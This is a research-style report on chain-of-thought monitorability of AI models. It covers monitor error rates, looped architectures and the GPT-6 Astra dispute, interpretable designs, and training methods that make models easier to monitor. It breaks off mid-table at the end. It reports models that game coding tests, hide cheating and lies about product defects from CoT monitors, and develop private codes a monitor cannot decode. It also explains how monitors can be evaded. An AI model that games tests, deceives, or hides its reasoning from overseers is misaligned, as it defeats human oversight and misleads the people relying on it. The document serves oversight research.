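Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain far more misconduct than real use does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict unethical actions, and adjusted the results to a misconduct rate of 8 percent. Even at that rate, 800 times the one in the example, no model both caught at least 75 percent of the misconduct and was right in at least 70 percent of its alarms.

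*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends starting from the number of cases that people can review. A team that can read 1,000 transcripts per million episodes needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Raising the monitor's threshold can achieve that rate only if the scores are fine-grained enough. If 1 percent of honest episodes receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will give a false-alarm rate of at least 1 percent. A monitor that answers only yes or no always has this problem.

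### Adding a second check

Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates checks every flagged episode, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It confirms 81 of the 90 real cases but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 45 percent of the remaining alarms are then real, but the two monitors together catch only 81 percent of misconduct, down from 90 percent with the first alone. A third independent check would leave about 73 real cases and one false alarm.

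If the monitors make the same mistakes, most of this benefit disappears. The table shows what happens when their errors are correlated, both on honest episodes and on misconduct:

| Correlation of errors | Real cases flagged by both | False alarms flagged by both | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 1,090 | 7% |
| 0.39 | 85 | 3,961 | 2% |
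| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves eleven times as many false alarms as independent checks would, because the second monitor also flags 11 percent of the honest episodes that the first one flags, compared with 1 percent of honest episodes overall.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured the average correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

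k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

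*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

Neither study tested monitors of AI agents, so the correlation could be higher or lower for those monitors. But both studies suggest that a second language model reading the same transcript is a poor independent check. Anthropic's tests on jailbreaks suggested that a probe may be a better one. A person who reruns the agent's code has a different source of evidence.

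Developers can measure this correlation for false alarms without any examples of misconduct. They can run both monitors on many episodes they are confident are honest, and count how often the second flags an episode that the first wrongly flagged.

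## Choosing an architecture that keeps reasoning visible

When better sensors and better statistics still leave too much error, an engineer can redesign the machine. For a language model, that means changing the architecture, which limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it has to produce text. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, this limit is low enough that long reasoning has to pass through text. The limit is a side effect of the design, and newer designs can weaken or remove it.

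### Why long reasoning passes through text

At each token, every layer of a transformer uses what the layer below it computed for that token and earlier ones. Information can move up through the layers and forwards through the text, but it can't move down, so in a model with 60 layers, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 layers. A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence.

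Writing a token gets around the limit. The token comes out at the top of the stack and goes back in at the bottom, so the next pass can start from a result that took 60 steps to reach. If we count each layer as one step, a calculation with S dependent steps in a model with L layers needs at least

⌈S/L⌉ − 1

written tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,200 steps and 60 layers, that is 19 tokens.

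*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues for reading a model's chain of thought (CoT) partly because a transformer has to use it as working memory once a task takes enough steps in sequence. The most severe risks, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's computers, probably require long planning that depends on this memory. Models also learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand the CoT. The paper calls this combination the externalized reasoning property. It distinguishes a model's need to think out loud on hard tasks from its tendency to do so on easier ones, and considers only the need a possible basis for reliable detection.

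Nineteen tokens make a short sentence, and reasoning models often write thousands, so the layer count can't explain most of what a monitor reads. Most of that text must come from habit, or from the model using its layers inefficiently, and either could change. The paper says it is unclear how much of the misconduct monitors have caught so far appeared in the CoT because the model needed to write it.

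The number of sequential steps a problem takes also depends on the method. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds, and a transformer can do all the additions in a round at the same time. If a model learns methods like this in training, it can solve harder problems without writing out intermediate steps, even with the same number of layers.

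Some information can also bypass the text. When a model processes a later token, it can use an earlier token's activations directly in any layer above the one that produced them. The text only has to carry results from higher layers back to lower ones. A model could in principle keep a motive in its activations and write down only the intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that a CoT might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden, and that a model might give its words private meanings. It also leaves open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, especially once developers routinely trust agents with high-stakes work.

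### What looping adds

Suppose a looped transformer has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 of them r times before it produces a token. Its depth per token is then 40 + 20r, and the minimum amount of writing for the 1,200-step calculation falls as r rises:

| Passes through the middle layers | Sequential layers per token | Fewest written tokens for 1,200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no looping) | 60 | 19 |
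| 2 | 80 | 14 |
| 4 | 120 | 9 |
| 10 | 240 | 4 |
| 58 | 1,200 | 0 |

The model has the same number of weights in every row. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A developer whose customers complain about their bills has a reason to want that saving.

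Looping alone does not remove the CoT. A looped model still writes a token after each full forward pass, and its later steps still build on what it wrote. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding the CoT. Two extra loops through 20 layers add as much depth as 40 extra layers, but without extra weights to store. This makes depth easier to increase in a looped model, so a developer who has started looping can go a long way down the table without building a larger network.

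The connections between tokens may matter more than the number of passes. In the table, the first pass at a new token reads only first-pass activations from earlier tokens. A designer could save memory by storing only the last pass's activations for each token and letting the next token's first pass read those. Information could then travel from the end of one token's loop to the start of the next's, and the hidden chain would grow with every token, regardless of what the model wrote. That would be close to the continuous feedback that Liu and colleagues proved can make a model's state impossible to recover from its outputs. It would also slow training, because the software could no longer process every token of a text at once.

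A developer can still record the activations from every pass of a looped model, but looping moves reasoning out of a form that people can read directly and into one that they need a probe to read.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, also called looping. Some researchers took this as a first step towards "neuralese", their word for reasoning in activations that humans can't read.

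Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the design was potentially reckless. He noted that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If the model had done more of its reasoning in activations, investigators would have had less evidence.

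Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, was more concerned about precedent, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He wanted an industry-wide standard for monitorability, backed by both technical specifications and political will.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

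Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why the figure is reassuring. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little in a single step, so a model with at most twice its depth must still write down much of its reasoning. In the table, doubling the model's depth from 60 layers to 120 cuts the minimum from 19 tokens to nine. This is a real loss of visibility, but much smaller than the loss in the bottom row. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the original report very bad if true, called the clarification great news but urged companies to go no further.

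The reply did not settle whether Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card measures how much monitorability Astra lost relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack, the loss was significant at most output lengths, even for a monitor that saw the full context, including the agent's actions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, notes that Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less evidence.

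The card also reports chain-of-thought controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on demand. Astra successfully controlled 60.9 percent of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Part of the serial-depth argument still holds. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning within unrelated text when a task required that reasoning, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct the model can carry out without a CoT. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this conclusion understates the risk, because an agent could use its CoT for the innocent parts of a harmful task and leave out what they are for. This objection seems mechanically right, since the layer count only shows that some intermediate results have to appear in the text.

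### Was looping to blame?

Tomek Korbak, a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* who was then at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct training pressure on the CoT. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons for the longer trend. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they train directly and text they leave alone. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

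*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the fall but argues that it can't explain all of it. Its main evidence is a UK AISI test of how well models do mathematics without a CoT. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the problems the model can handle. The post puts Astra's at about 30 minutes, compared with the five to nine minutes expected from its general capability. UK AISI warned that it had little time for the analysis and that Astra may have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate the estimate.

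Even if the estimate is right, looping may not be the cause. Doubling a model's depth at most doubles the number of steps it can do in sequence, but nobody knows how many minutes of human work an extra layer is worth. Comparing the same model trained with and without looping would be a clean test. OpenAI could do this on a small scale, but outsiders can't do it for Astra.

Architecture is still the easiest of the suspected causes to regulate. An auditor with access to a model's design could count the longest path between one written token and the next without interpreting any activations, and a standard of the kind Kokotajlo asked for could set a maximum. OpenAI has made a looser promise not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without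 showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice now has developers report it in a filing to the EU's AI Office.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also suggested that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and record the decision if they deploy it. A depth limit would make such decisions easier to check, though models could still get better at using the depth they have.

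### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and model-generated data

Ten weeks after the dispute began, OpenAI published a study of four parts of a model's development: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning (RL) and training on data generated by other models. The study used two proxies for monitorability, which were how capable a model is without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and how well it can control what its chain of thought says (CoT controllability). A model with high no-CoT capability has less need to write down its reasoning, and one with high CoT controllability may be able to make what it writes uninformative.

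| Change in development | Effect that OpenAI found |
| --- | --- |
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better reasoning without a CoT |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without a CoT |
| Reinforcement learning | Can make the CoT more controllable |
| Model-generated data | Can make the CoT more controllable |

The second row shows that architecture can make written reasoning less necessary. This qualifies Pachocki's reply but doesn't contradict it, since architecture may still have had little effect in Astra. The first row supports the claim that monitoring would get harder anyway.

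The result in the third row is the reverse of an earlier finding. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models had more control over their CoT, but that control decreased with more post-training and longer reasoning. By September, Korbak was reporting that controllability had risen during RL, which had not happened with previous models. A developer therefore can't assume that a training method harmless for one generation will be harmless for the next. It is not clear why the direction changed.

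OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. They measure what a model can do, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out by default. Controlling the CoT when a prompt asks for it is also different from doing so unprompted while hiding something. Conversely, if a model began to write its reasoning in a private code, its monitorability would fall sharply, but its no-CoT capability might not change.

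The two proxies are not independent evidence either. Korbak found them strongly correlated across a few generations of models, so a single underlying improvement may explain a rise in both. Still, Astra did worse on both the proxies and direct tests of monitorability, which is some reason to take the proxies and OpenAI's forecast based on them seriously.

### Perplexity and silent reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

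perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if it had picked at random among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better, and pretraining is meant to reduce it.

Pretraining may improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought (CoT) because people often leave out their working. If a web page contains "37 × 48 = 1,776", a model trained on it has to predict the answer straight after the equals sign, without writing any intermediate steps. A model that can do the multiplication within its layers will give the right digits a higher probability, so pretraining rewards this kind of unwritten calculation wherever an author skipped steps.

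draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the link. The post, from December, finds that the perplexity of a base model (one that has been through pretraining only) is strongly correlated with the no-CoT capability of the finished model that developers make from it. It argues that changes of architecture such as looping can add a further increase, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relation between the two quantities, as OpenAI has done.

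Researchers measure no-CoT capability by stopping a model from writing anything before its answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use, scheming and hidden messages. It measured each question's difficulty as the average time a person would need to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks the researchers had no human times and used a language model's estimates instead, so the time horizons, which are given in minutes, are less exact than they appear.

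Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, but they also differ in size, architecture and later training, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the gain comes from perplexity itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity depends on the test text and on how the software splits text into tokens, which makes comparisons between companies difficult.

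OpenAI's published record allows a rough check of whether perplexity drives silent reasoning. Perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If perplexity is the driver, no-CoT capability should have grown slowly for most of that period and quickly in 2026. Astra's jump fits that pattern, but looping could also explain it, because looping and the improvement in perplexity arrived at about the same time.

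Developers can decline to loop their models, but they would lose some efficiency, and few will give up lower perplexity, which makes a base model better. A partial solution is to deploy a smaller model that reasons for longer, accepting what OpenAI called the "monitorability tax".

### Mamba in observable form

Some researchers have tried to design visibility in, and the most literal attempt borrows from control engineering. The layers of a Mamba model update its internal state by state-space equations with matrices A, B and C. An engineer can choose the pattern of A and C so that the system always passes the rank test. With two state variables, this pattern, the observable canonical form, is

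A = [0, −a₀; 1, −a₁], C = [0, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows of A. Then CA = [1, −a₁], which is never a multiple of [0, 1], so the rank is 2 for any values of a₀ and a₁. Training can change those two numbers freely without making the state unobservable.

Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mamba*, built language models along these lines in controllable and observable forms. They reported that perplexity improved by 5 percent over the original Mamba and training time fell by 3 percent. On those figures, the constraint doesn't worsen perplexity or slow training, at least in small models.

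An overseer also learns very little from it. We can rewrite the two vats from the chemical plant, with the thermometer that reads x₁ + 0.1x₂, in this form with a₀ = 0.45 and a₁ = −1.4. The second state variable becomes the thermometer's reading, and the first becomes −0.5x₁ − 0.09x₂, which is not the temperature of anything. The fast vat is still as hard to estimate, with an error of about 12σ, because the thermometer and the heat leak haven't changed.

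A Mamba layer in observable canonical form has the same limitation. Its state can be recovered from the layer's outputs, but those outputs are activations, not text. A developer with the weights could already copy the state directly, and the canonical form doesn't supply the missing function F. Because the form is chosen for algebraic convenience, using it doesn't make the trained state variables more likely to match concepts that people have names for.

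### Sparse weights

A different approach is to make the calculation itself easier to follow. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron may take input from thousands of others and take part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. At that rate, a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would use two on average.

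The researchers then chose simple tasks in Python code and, for each one, removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. A person can read this circuit and check it by deleting a connection and seeing whether the model fails in the expected way.

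At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of equal ability. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than deployed systems have.

Of the designs considered here, this one comes closest to something a human can understand, but people have only used it to understand simple behaviour, such as how a small model matched quotation marks. It is unknown whether an agent's plan to cheat could also be broken down into a dozen labelled parts. In the near term, it may be more realistic to train a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one, for which the paper has preliminary results.

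### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first computes a list of named concepts that people want to know, c = g(x), and then computes its answer from that list alone, y = f(c). In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used this design to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Their model estimated features that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs, and calculated the grade from those. It was about as accurate as a standard model, and a doctor who saw a wrong feature could correct it and get a new grade.

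In control engineering terms, the designer builds F into the system, so the chosen functions of the state are observable by construction. The drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts and label examples of each. Radiologists can do that for bone spurs, but researchers have few trustworthy labels for an intention to deceive, which also makes deception detectors hard to test.

Even well-labelled concepts can carry information beyond their labels. If the model reports a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, the difference between 0.31 and 0.32 may be meaningless to a doctor but still carry information that the rest of the network uses. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that such scores leak this kind of information. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces the leakage but usually lowers accuracy.

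Generating text makes the problem harder, because no short list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose its next word. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) therefore added unlabelled neurons alongside the named ones and trained the unlabelled neurons to carry no information about the named concepts. This keeps the listed concepts visible, but a form of misconduct that nobody listed can pass through the unlabelled neurons, just as it can through the activations of an ordinary model.

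The CoT of a standard transformer is a bottleneck too, although some reasoning can bypass it. Long step-by-step calculations have to pass through it, and its "concepts" are ordinary words whose meanings the model learned from human text. Nobody had to label them, so making this bottleneck readable takes unusually little effort. However, no designer has fixed what the words must mean or which facts must appear, and training can change both.

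## Training a model to be easier to monitor

An engineer who can't install a second thermometer could let more heat leak from the fast vat to the existing one. If the leak were five times as large, so that the thermometer read x₁ + 0.5x₂, the worst error would fall from about 12σ to 2.4σ. Developers can try something similar by training a model to put more of what a monitor needs into its chain of thought (CoT). Their three main options are to keep training pressure off the CoT, to reward the model when a monitor judges it accurately, and to reward it when the CoT carries information about the output.

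### Keeping pressure off the CoT

OpenAI gives two reasons why a chain of thought (CoT) may be informative if developers don't reward or penalize its content. First, a model that is never penalized for what it writes in the CoT learns to treat it as private, so it has no incentive to hide anything there. Second, training favors CoTs that help the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text should contain thinking that contributes to that answer.

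This option needs no labels and no extra compute, and it is close to what frontier developers already do. But it can't increase monitorability, only preserve it, because ordinary training rewards a chain of thought for leading to a good answer, and the facts a monitor needs may not help with that.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training can make a model's chain of thought (CoT) less revealing even if only the output is rewarded. This can happen in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking CoTs as well. And because the output builds on the CoT, a safe-looking CoT makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper's two remedies improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance.

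### Rewarding a monitor's accuracy

The direct approach is to reward the model whenever a monitor that reads its CoT reaches the right verdict. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in *Reasoning under pressure* (2025). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggests that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little guidance about how to change its CoT. The gains may also be specific to the monitor used in training. A more basic problem is that developers have to label the misconduct, and they can't label kinds they haven't anticipated.

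Where good labels exist, though, this reward can work very well. Anwar and colleagues also ran training experiments in the February 2026 paper, since revised, where they derived their bounds on monitor accuracy. In one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote short Python programs. Each problem came with three tests, but the model was shown only two, and the task reward depended only on those. The model could therefore get the full task reward by returning the two expected answers. It got a second reward when a monitor reading its CoT classified it as honest.

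With those two rewards, the model ended up cheating on 72 percent of problems, and the monitor was right only 28 percent of the time. The researchers then added a third reward, worth +1 when the monitor's verdict matched the truth and −1 when it didn't. Cheating fell to 5 percent and the monitor's accuracy rose to 94 percent.

Some of this success has little to do with the CoT. The model received +1 for the monitor's approval or −1 for its disapproval, and another +1 if the monitor was right or −1 if it was wrong. An honest program that won approval received 1 + 1 = 2. A cheating program received 1 − 1 = 0 if it fooled the monitor and −1 + 1 = 0 if it didn't. Because the reward now depended on the true labels, the model gained more from writing honest code than from fooling the monitor. A developer with such labels could reward honest code directly. When the researchers did that, the model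 cheated on 7 percent of problems and the monitor was right 92 percent of the time.

### Rewarding information about the output

The third option needs neither labels nor a monitor. It rewards the mutual information between the CoT and the output, given the prompt. To estimate this, the training software samples n CoTs for one prompt, each followed by its own output, and calculates how probable every output is under every CoT. In the October paper, Anwar and colleagues define the reward for pair i as

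rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here x is the prompt, zᵢ is the CoT, oᵢ is the output, |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens, and π is the model's own probability. The first term measures how well the output's own CoT predicts it, and the second measures how well the group's CoTs predict it on average.

Suppose one CoT plans a general solution and another plans to return the expected answers. An output has probability 0.8 under its own CoT and 0.2 under the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the output and its CoT is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, divided by the output's length, which gives 0.047 for a ten-token output. If the output is equally probable under both CoTs, the reward is zero, however sensible the reasoning looks.

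The reward can also be negative. If the model writes the output that its CoT made unlikely, it gets log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. When each CoT leads to its favoured output 80 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. This average equals the mutual information between the CoT and the output in this example.

The method needs fairly little extra compute because the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, already samples a group of responses to each prompt. But the software has to score every output under every CoT, so a group of eight needs 64 scores and a group of 16 needs 256. Before the division, the estimate for any pair of CoT and output cannot exceed log n, where n is the group's size.

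In the February paper, Anwar and colleagues used three tasks to compare this reward with the one for monitor accuracy. One was difficult mathematics with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. Another was translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The task reward for translation checked only that the result compiled, so a model could be rewarded for submitting something trivial.

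| Rewards in training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and monitor's approval | 28% accuracy, 72% cheating | 6% accuracy, 97% cheating | 1% accuracy, 98% cheating |
| The same, plus monitor's accuracy | 94%, 5% | 94%, 1% | 81%, 6% |
| The same, plus mutual information | 89%, 12% | 94%, 1% | 51%, 26% |

On the first two tasks, the monitor's accuracy was almost as high with the mutual-information reward, which uses no labels, as with the labelled reward. On Lean, the mutual-information reward still raised accuracy a lot, but the monitor was right only about half the time.

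With this reward, the model answered 19 percent of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 26 percent with the monitor-accuracy reward. The strength of the reward also needs tuning for each model. When the researchers set it too high for a smaller Qwen model, the model wrote very simple CoTs followed by broken code, which maximized the information but didn't solve the problems.

### Two changes in the October method

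In February, the reward was meant to keep a model from becoming harder to monitor while it learned a task. The October paper instead uses the reward in a separate stage after other training, with no task reward and no feedback from a monitor.

The first directs training towards the least informative CoTs. Average informativeness can rise because the most informative CoTs improve, but this doesn't help overseers if the misconduct is in the least informative ones. The method therefore caps the rewards in each group at their 75th percentile. In a group of eight, the two most informative CoTs earn the same reward, and improving them further doesn't increase it.

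The second limits how far training can change the outputs that follow from a given CoT. For each prompt and CoT, the method compares the new model's output probabilities, π, with those of the starting model, π₀, using the chi-squared divergence:

D = Σₒ (π(o | x, z) − π₀(o | x, z))² / π₀(o | x, z)

Developers set a budget for D, and Anwar and colleagues used budgets between 0.2 and 1. A form of proportional-integral control, a standard tool of control engineering, keeps D near the budget. When D exceeds the budget, the controller gives more weight to the limit, and when D is below it, the controller gives more weight to the information reward. The reward adjusts how the model writes its CoT, while the limit adjusts how it writes its output.

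### Why a private code can earn a high reward

This kind of limit is necessary because mutual information doesn't depend on what words mean to a reader. Suppose the model writes "I will solve the general problem" before it cheats and "I will return the expected answers" before it writes honest code. The probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the reward doesn't change. The model can still predict its output from its CoT, but a monitor that takes the words literally will be wrong most of the time.

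Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this in February, before they added the limit. They had a small Qwen model solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and rewarded it for answering correctly while a monitor expected a wrong answer. A private code would have been the ideal strategy because it would have satisfied the monitor-fooling, task and mutual-information rewards.

Five training runs included the mutual-information reward. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it skipped some steps or wrote mistakes that it then ignored. In the fifth, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode, and this run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information. The researchers had told that run's monitor to accept missing steps, which closed off the easier strategy of skipping them. But the model also stopped solving the equations in that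 run, so the experiment shows that the reward can favour a private code, but not that a model of this size can do useful work in one.

The limit in the October method protects the ordinary meanings of words much better than it stops a model from turning filler into a code. Suppose the starting model cheats 95 percent of the time after writing that it will. Reducing that to 5 percent gives a D of about 17, far over any of the budgets. Now take a phrase that predicted nothing, after which the starting model cheats half the time. If the trained model cheats 80 percent of the time after that phrase, D is only 0.36, and if it always cheats, D is 1.

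It also treats the starting model as the standard. If that model already used a private code, the limit would help preserve it. One alternative is to calculate the information reward with the monitor's probabilities, because a monitor that can't decode a CoT can't use it to predict the output. The February paper suggests this but doesn't test it, and says it would probably make estimation and training harder.

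### Revealing conduct or replacing it

The limit roughly fixes what follows from each CoT, but the model can still choose different CoTs. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways this can improve monitoring. In revelation, the model behaves as before but writes a CoT that exposes what it is doing. In replacement, the model switches to a CoT that leads to different behavior.

One coding problem, converting degrees to radians, shows both. The visible tests used 90 and 60 degrees. The starting model wrote the correct formula in its CoT, then submitted code that returned two stored numbers. After one retraining run, the model still submitted the stored numbers, but it wrote in its CoT that it would check for 90 and 60 and handle only those cases. After another run, it wrote a general solution that passed all the tests.

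The experiment started with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had learned to conceal its cheating from a CoT monitor. The researchers evaluated it on 192 new problems, with four programs for each, and retrained it five times with the full method. They also ran three comparisons. One rewarded only longer CoTs, because *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor. Another removed the focus on the least informative CoTs, and the third removed the limit on changes to what follows from them.

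| Training | Mean CoT length (tokens) | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating flagged (recall) | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Without the focus | 182 | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Without the limit | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

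Length explains little of the gain in recall. The last two rows have higher recall than the full method, but their alarms are weaker evidence of cheating. With the full method, the monitor is nearly ten times as likely to flag a cheating program as an honest or merely wrong one. That ratio falls to 3.5 without the focus and 2.7 without the limit. Before retraining, the monitor was no more likely to flag a cheating program than one that didn't cheat.

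Replacement accounts for most of the improvement. Before retraining, about 85 percent of all programs cheated and got past the monitor, compared with 17 percent afterwards. If the cheating rate had fallen as it did but the monitor's recall had stayed at 1.4 percent, that share would still have dropped to 26 percent. Revelation accounts for the remaining nine points.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers had one version write the CoT and the other write the code:

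| CoT written by | Code written by | Correct programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Starting model | 12.0% |
| Starting model | Retrained model | 10.8% |
| Retrained model | Starting model | 47.6% |
| Retrained model | Retrained model | 48.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the CoT. The starting model could already write correct code when it had a suitable plan, so retraining mainly taught it to write such plans. A given CoT led to correct code about equally often before and after retraining, which is also good evidence that the limit worked.

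Retraining exposed some cheating that the model used to conceal, rather than only removing the cheating that was hard to spot. On problems where both versions cheated, recall was 37.8 percent for the retrained model and below 2 percent for the starting model. On the starting model's most common kind of cheating, in which the code checks for the inputs of the visible tests, recall was 42.4 percent for the retrained model and again below 2 percent for the starting model.

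The monitor still misses more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating, mostly because the CoT describes something other than the code the model writes. In a smaller sample, the monitor caught 65 of 88 cheating programs whose CoT matched the code, but only 6 of 56 whose CoT did not.

### Lying about product defects

Revelation played a larger part in a test with a customer-support agent. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered yes-or-no questions from customers of a fictional company about whether a product had a known defect. It could see internal reports that confirmed some of the defects. Earlier training on synthetic documents had led it to deny known defects and to keep its plans out of its CoT.

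Anwar and colleagues retrained the model twice and tested it on 200 new scenarios, 107 of which involved a real defect. Denials fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of responses about real defects, and honest disclosures rose from 17.3 to 74.6 percent. The monitor caught 93.1 percent of the remaining denials, up from 39.5 percent, while its false alarms fell from 9.4 to 0.8 percent. The model's chains of thought did not get longer.

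Denials that the monitor missed fell from about 34 percent of responses to about 2 percent. Fewer denials alone would have brought the figure down to about 15 percent, so much of the remaining drop came from revelation. In scenarios where the agent lied both before and after retraining, average recall rose from 38.6 to 92.6 percent.

The change in the agent's behavior is less certain than the change in the monitor's recall. The two runs differed widely in how often the agent lied, and the average denial rate rose from 14 percent at step 500 to 24.5 percent at step 700, even as recall kept improving. A developer who watched only recall would have missed the increase. Without the limit, the agent stopped lying entirely, which is complete replacement. That is better for the customer, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught a lie.

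### Restoring reasoning after compression

Developers also lose information from the CoT when they save money by training models to reason more briefly. Anwar and colleagues shortened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning by penalizing long responses, but only when every response in a group was correct. Another model then rated each CoT from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of these two ratings.

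Over 200 steps of compression, the average score on graduate-level science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Retraining recovered 56.3 percent of the loss and kept 80.2 percent of the token savings. When the researchers counted only the worst of four chains of thought for each question, retraining recovered 60.8 percent of the loss.

| Test | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
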